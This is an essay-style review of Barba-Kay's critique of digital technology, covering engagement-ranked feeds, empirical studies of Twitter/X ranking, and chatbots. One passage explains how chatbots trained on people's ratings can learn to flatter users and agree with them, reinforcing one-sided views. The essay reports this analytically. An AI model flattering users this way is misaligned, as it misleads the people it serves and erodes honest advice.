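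### Refusal, movements and duller phones

The book gives hardly any practical advice. "If you've started, stop; if you haven't, don't", Barba-Kay writes in the introduction, and people who can't stop should keep trying to think about what they are doing. Near the end he says the only ethical way to use digital technology is "to disobey it, to walk away". In a passage quoted in Salvo, he tells readers not to fight it directly and expects nothing better than "temporary, adaptive reprieves". He would rather say something "crazy true than falsely edifying".

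Refusing the internet fails, on his own terms, as a remedy for a whole society. In discussing the walk to work, he argued that people can't keep up an effort once it has become optional, and refusing the internet is about as optional as an effort can be. Refusal may still be worthwhile for other reasons, and a friend who manages without a smartphone does show that it can be done. Burton describes refusal as an existential choice rather than a wellness routine. The American Affairs reviewer compares it to monasticism, and distinguishes monks who leave the world to burn from monks whose example might help to renew it.

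A movement deals with the problem of optional effort more directly. The Friends of Attention want parent activism, legislation and collective resistance, modeled on the environmental movement of the 1960s. If all the parents in a class agree to wait before buying phones, no child has to be the only one without a phone. Such movements risk appealing mainly to people who already read books about attention. Klion asked Hayes whether going offline would become one more thing that marks educated liberals as snobs, and Hayes answered that "you have to start somewhere". Jennings dislikes the Friends' suggestion of a "gym for the mind" partly because going to the gym is such a middle-class habit.

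Making technology more boring is a different kind of remedy from either, because people would go on using it. This remedy is also hard to reconcile with the book, because if the problems belong to the structure of digital technology, a duller feed only reduces them. "Boring" can also mean working so smoothly that nobody thinks about it, as mains electricity does. That is close to how Barba-Kay describes a natural technology, and phones that were boring in this way would be what he fears.

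A phone could also be boring in the sense that it didn't reward more attention than the task required. Its owner would buy a train ticket and find nothing else to do there. Feeds would end, and nobody would see how many people had liked a post. Understood this way, the essay's remedy fits the book's argument quite well, because the friction would return without anyone having to choose it every evening. It would also help people take the book's advice, since a dull phone is easier to walk away from.

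But a company that made its phones duller would lose customers to its competitors, so the change would need laws, public money or a large number of people demanding it together. Barba-Kay would then need lawmakers, as Zuboff does, and a movement, as the Friends do. He would also be asking for redesign, as Williams does. Williams compares his own proposals to a steering wheel rather than a brake pedal. Barba-Kay would presumably prefer the brake, but he would still be proposing a reform.

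### The executive's email

In *From My Inbox*, Barba-Kay (2023) gives the last nine pages of the book to the executive's email, which the chapter's summary describes as a fictional response by an imaginary skeptic.

The executive first accuses critics like Barba-Kay of hypocrisy, saying they type their screeds on a new iMac and "squeak with joy" when an article picks up a few retweets. Hypocrisy doesn't make their criticism wrong, since a smoker can be right that cigarettes are harmful. Barba-Kay has already conceded the point, writing that nothing is more commonplace than going online to deplore the internet, and asking, "Where else are we supposed to go?"

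In the executive's better version of the charge, criticism has become "just another commodity" and the critics are attacking something they "don't really want to destroy". People may buy the book, feel that they have faced the problem, and carry on as before. The Point's reviewer thinks readers have used denunciations of modern life in this way since Rousseau, because a little self-awareness eases the conscience. This could be the book's main effect even if every argument in it is sound. Barba-Kay can't answer the charge by arguing, because answering it would take readers who actually put their phones away.

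The second charge is that he ignores what users want. In the executive's list, which The European Conservative quotes, people want a deal on some nice stuff, some amusement, a feeling of connection, "a bit of attention", and to be no worse off than most of their neighbours. One reply is that many users also want to use their phones less, as most participants in the trial of blocking mobile internet did. That reply would be enough for Williams but not for Barba-Kay, who also objects to scrolling by people who are happy doing it.

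Barba-Kay gives a deeper reply elsewhere in the book: "our most vivid experiences of delight are encounters rather than choices". Few people could have described their closest friend before they met. A service that gives people what they ask for will be bad at giving them what they didn't know to ask for. The executive could rightly answer that people often meet friends online. Barba-Kay's reply is a reason not to measure a good life by satisfied wants, but it doesn't show that the internet never provides anything better.

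The executive also claims to be making people safer, healthier and more comfortable, and asks whether this is not "the highest end". Barba-Kay prints no reply. The Point's reviewer imagines him saying "No", which is enough to decline a job offer but doesn't answer the claim about safety and health. The same reviewer carries a satellite device for calling help when hiking in the desert, and it would be absurd to say that the ethical thing is to leave it at home.

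*Attention Stuffed* calls for duller technology, which suggests a better answer than "No". Most of what keeps people safe and healthy on the executive's list comes from technology that is already boring, such as hospital records, weather warnings and that satellite device. People don't stay up late looking at these, and they could keep all of them while making the feeds duller. But to give this answer, Barba-Kay would have to stop treating digital technology as a single system and tell his readers which parts of it to give up.

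## Recommendation systems and the shaping of preference

Feeds fit Barba-Kay's argument better than any other part of digital technology, because the software that shows people things also measures how they respond. This software, called a recommendation system, predicts how a user will respond to each item it could show her and uses those predictions to choose what she sees and in what order.

### How ranking works

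When a user opens an app, the system first gathers candidates, such as recent posts from the accounts she follows. It then estimates how likely she is to respond to each in various ways. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. Whatever the user does next becomes data for later predictions.

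Suppose a system can recommend a video or an essay, and predicts whether the user will finish each one and whether she would call it worthwhile if asked. Which one it recommends depends a great deal on how it weights those predictions.

| | Chance she finishes it | Chance she calls it worthwhile | Score from finishing alone | Score with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
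| Essay | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If only finishing counts, the video ranks first, by 0.6 to 0.3. If finishing and her opinion count equally, the essay ranks first, by 0.5 to 0.4, and it ranks first whenever her opinion makes up more than three-eighths of the score. Both rankings use the same predictions, which may all be correct, and differ only in how much weight somebody at the company decided to give her opinion.

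Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that, when scoring posts, X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted favourite. At that ratio, a 2 percent chance of a reply adds as much to a post's score as a 54 percent chance of a favourite.

Michel and Gandon (2024), in *Pay Attention*, call the cycle a "self-reinforcing recommendation loop". They point out that the interface limits what users can tell the system. On Facebook, the button for liking a post is always visible, but the option to report it is at the bottom of a submenu, and there is no button for agreeing with half of a post.

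### Planned routes

Barba-Kay discusses this kind of tracking late in his fourth chapter, in passages quoted in a review for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation. Companies record "not just what I click on, but in what order", as well as how often and for how long. This lets them plan users' routes in advance (page 229), while users feel that "we are our own bosses every step of the way" (page 228). He argues that the more our choices online seem to reflect our own preferences, the stronger the sign that they are "utterly refashioning those very preferences" (page 229). Digital technology, he writes, captivates our intentions "by seeming to answer to them" and then gets us to reinterpret them in the terms it offers (page 237).

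Search suggestions are one example of how recommendation systems shape preference. In The New Atlantis, Burton reports Barba-Kay's remark that Google aims to "put your own words in your mouth" before you have finished the thought. A woman with a vague worry about her marriage might type "why is my husband" and tap the closest of the suggested endings. She has now asked a definite question, and may well believe it was the one she had in mind.

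The sentence about refashioned preferences is less convincing, because it uses the absence of any felt pressure as evidence of pressure. People would feel free whether a system had remade their preferences or guessed them correctly. Telling these cases apart requires separating three claims that Barba-Kay treats as one.

One claim is that feeds predict what people want. Another is that they exploit weak moments. The woman in the ranking example would rather read the essay, and would say so, but late at night she taps the video. Nobody at the company has to intend this. As Michel and Gandon explain, the software finds features of posts that happen to work on a psychological weakness, without identifying the weakness itself. The most ambitious claim is that feeds change what people want, so that after a year of videos she no longer cares about essays.

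In *Autonomy of attention*, the philosopher Kaisa Kärki distinguishes agency of attention from autonomy of attention. Someone who decides to look at her phone has agency, because the decision is hers and isn't automatic. She has autonomy only if her views about what deserves her attention can effectively interfere with such decisions. A feed that exploits her weak moments leaves her with agency but reduces her autonomy.

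Changes in what people want are as much of a problem for Kärki as they are for Williams. Kärki thinks something is wrong when a person copies a friend and revises her own values until they permit excessive time on the phone, but leaves it partly to the person's community to determine what is wrong. Barba-Kay would need to say more, because he thinks the whole community has revised its values together.

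### Testing for weak moments

Feeds can almost certainly predict what will hold people's attention. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed for years, and according to *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on giving users more control over their feeds, that group saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users as of November 2021. But this difference doesn't measure whether the other users were glad to have seen the extra posts.

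In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. They preferred the ranked tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, a smaller difference than would be expected if the ranking were simply giving people what they wanted. Among political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

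This is fairly good evidence that the ranking exploits reactions people don't endorse, at least in politics. The evidence is weak outside politics, since users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall and felt happier as well as angrier after reading them. Survey answers can also be misleading because people may tell researchers what they think they ought to want, which is partly why economists have usually trusted what people choose over what they say. Since Milli and colleagues didn't alter anyone's feed, their study cannot show whether the ranking changed what people wanted.

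Epstein and colleagues compared feeds with users' values instead of their opinions of single posts. They studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, scoring posts for values such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. They calculated the rank correlation between each user's own values and those in the feed, which ranges from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse order, with 0 meaning no relationship. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. But the values that the ranking promoted among those posts correlated slightly negatively with the users' own, at -0.15. The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, at -0.23, compared with -0.04 among Republicans. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

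Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are responsible. People tend to like and repost what agrees with their values, but they also reply to posts that annoy them, and X counts replies heavily. A Democrat who argues with a post she detests may therefore get more posts like it. This is plausible, but the data on individual engagement come from only 961 events among 149 people, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

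If the study's findings are right, the feed is a strange mirror, because it shows people much that they dislike. Barba-Kay's emphasis on frictionlessness also looks misplaced here, since quarrelling keeps users on the feed. He could answer that a quarrel they can leave whenever they like isn't much of an encounter. The study does support him on one important point. Participants in both parties thought the feed favoured their own values more than it did, so they were wrong about what the ranking was doing to them.

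### Testing for change

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarizes an experiment on whether feeds change people. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active X users to the platform's curated feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the curated one engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected people's party loyalties or how hostile they felt toward the other side.

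The lopsided result suggests that a ranked feed may keep influencing users after they switch it off. One possible reason is that people follow accounts the ranking has shown them. As Milli and colleagues point out, their chronological feeds then contain the ranking's earlier choices. Barba-Kay could fairly cite this as a case of a system still guiding people after they have stopped using it.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. For six months, a browser extension re-ranked the feeds that five groups saw on their computers, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. One alternative ranking replaced political posts with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. Another added news from reliable sources. On average, the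 alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

That is a small effect, although the extension didn't work on phones, where people could still see their usual feeds. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Active time rose by about 19 seconds a day on X and fell by about 22 on Facebook. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences under the new rankings, which followed the researchers' idea of what would be good for people. This result fits Barba-Kay's view rather well.

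Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that brought back chronological order, found no effect on political attitudes. Stray and colleagues suggest that their rankings would have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone, because the people who write posts would adapt too. Writers would also adapt to the existing rankings. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't measure the effects a ranking has by changing what everyone else writes, and Barba-Kay is concerned with changes on that scale.

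These experiments test whether feeds change political attitudes. Barba-Kay's most ambitious claim is close to this but different: that feeds remake what people want. Someone can become more conservative and still want the same things from their evenings. A direct test would give people different feeds for a year, then offer them all the same hundred posts and compare what they chose and what they said they valued. The claim is plausible, but without a test like this, the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that feeds exploit weak moments.

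### Asking people what they want

If feeds go wrong by relying on clicks, companies could rely more on what people say they want. Many already do this to a small extent, with surveys about individual posts and buttons for seeing less of something. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. This is difficult in practice because people answer surveys far less often than they click.

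Researchers have built more thorough versions. The system in *Bonsai* lets users describe in ordinary language what they want from a feed, and builds one to match. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a way to re-rank tweets by the values a user endorses in a questionnaire. In a test of the method, 141 participants compared pairs of feeds and tried to identify the one shaped by a particular value. This kind of test can show whether the method works as intended, but not whether anyone is better off with the new feed.

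Judging by what he says elsewhere, Barba-Kay would probably answer that these feeds still serve the wish to be obeyed. He counts obedience among the ideals people pursue through their devices, and in a passage The New Atlantis quotes, he describes handing over judgment to data as "a desire to obey ourselves writ large". A feed that follows a user's considered instructions would obey her better than one that guesses from her clicks, but it would still give her only what she asked for.

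Some of Milli and colleagues' results support this answer. They re-ranked about twenty tweets for each participant, based on what the participant had said about them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. The researchers caution that twenty tweets is a small pool and may have contained few civil posts from the other side. In another version, the researchers, rather than the users, chose to break ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side.

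The answer goes too far if it covers everything people might ask for. A user can request a feed that stops after twenty minutes, or one that includes the best arguments against her own politics. She is then asking for something that will frustrate her later, which is close to what Kärki means by autonomy of attention. Obeying oneself isn't always a form of self-worship, since people also do it when they keep a New Year's resolution. Barba-Kay could reply, as he does about walking to work, that people can't keep up an effort once it is optional, and that she will cancel the instruction as soon as the feed stops. That is a real weakness, but designers could address much of it by delaying cancellations until the next morning.

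Asking her is less useful if the feed has already changed what she wants. Suppose that after a year of videos, her chance of finishing the video has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, and her chance of calling it worthwhile from 0.2 to 0.5. With equal weights, the video now scores 0.65 and beats the essay, which still scores 0.5. The company's records would look much the same whether the system had changed her taste or learned more about it. Barba-Kay's objection to stated preferences is strongest in this case, which is also the one researchers have tested least.

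### A flattering "someone"

Barba-Kay wrote about talking machines before ChatGPT, with assistants such as Siri and Alexa in mind. In a passage quoted in Salvo, he describes the device as being at its owner's "flattering disposal" and writes of creating "the image of a personality that is like ours", a "someone" who exists only to please. In a harsher passage, quoted in American Affairs, he says people give these devices personalities because it is fun to order them about, and that the aim is "to make another person in our image so that we can then control them".

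This describes a chatbot much better than it describes Alexa. A man who has fallen out with his brother can tell a chatbot about it at midnight and get a patient, sympathetic reply. A friend might know the brother or be tired of hearing about him. The chatbot has only the man's side of the story, so even without flattering him it may leave him surer that he was right.

Chatbots can also learn to flatter through training, which is based partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will favour agreement, even if no developer intended this. These ratings are stated preferences rather than clicks, so asking people what they want could itself produce the flattering "someone" that Barba-Kay describes.

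Barba-Kay overstates when he calls this "someone" entirely subservient. Current chatbots refuse some requests and correct some of their users' mistakes, and developers can train them to do more of both. But users who dislike being corrected can start a new conversation, which they can't do with a brother.

The American Affairs reviewer extends the argument to "AI girlfriends", who are always available and never start an argument, and cites a survey in which 25 percent of young adults thought chatbots could replace real-life romance. The survey measured people's expectations of chatbots, not how chatbots affect users. The reviewer also says that even the best chatbots are generally stilted and unconvincing, so users must be supplying the personality themselves. That judgment is dated, since chatbots now converse fluently for hours and users need to imagine much less.

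### What machines cannot do

Barba-Kay's most urgent worry about artificial intelligence in the book was that humans would lose control of military systems. His longer-term worry, according to The Point's reviewer, was that people would redefine intelligence to match the machines. "The more we see ourselves in it", he writes, "the more it becomes us, the more we become it." The reviewer, writing in May 2024, understands him to mean that AI cannot judge, deliberate or contemplate. It cannot tell anyone whether to go to war, whom to marry or what God is, and people may learn to stop asking such questions.

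If Barba-Kay means that AI cannot reason well about such things, the claim is no longer true. A current system will set out the case for and against a marriage, ask about facts the user left out, and say which way it leans. Such systems also find new mathematical proofs, so it is hard to maintain that they only follow rote procedures. Barba-Kay could mean instead that judging involves answering for the result. A chatbot does not live with the consequences of a marriage it recommends, and better reasoning would not change that, but this concerns responsibility more than intelligence.

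The reviewer's account of the danger also needs revising. The reviewer's concern was that people would stop thinking because they had come to think like robots, not because robots did all their thinking for them. The second possibility now looks at least as serious. People still ask whom to marry, but they can put the question to a machine that answers it well, and the better its answers are, the less reason they have to work through the question themselves.

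Barba-Kay's argument about deferring to data also covers recommendation systems. He writes on page 235, in a passage quoted by The Gospel Coalition, that when people defer to data they "alienate the site of judgment" from themselves and choose to forget that other people made the system. The reviewer's example is an American football coach who takes a risk because the analytics recommend it. He may not understand the calculation, but he can point to it if the play fails and critics complain. The analytics may well be better than his instincts. Barba-Kay objects that the coach no longer has to account for the decision, and this objection would apply just as much if the advice were usually right.
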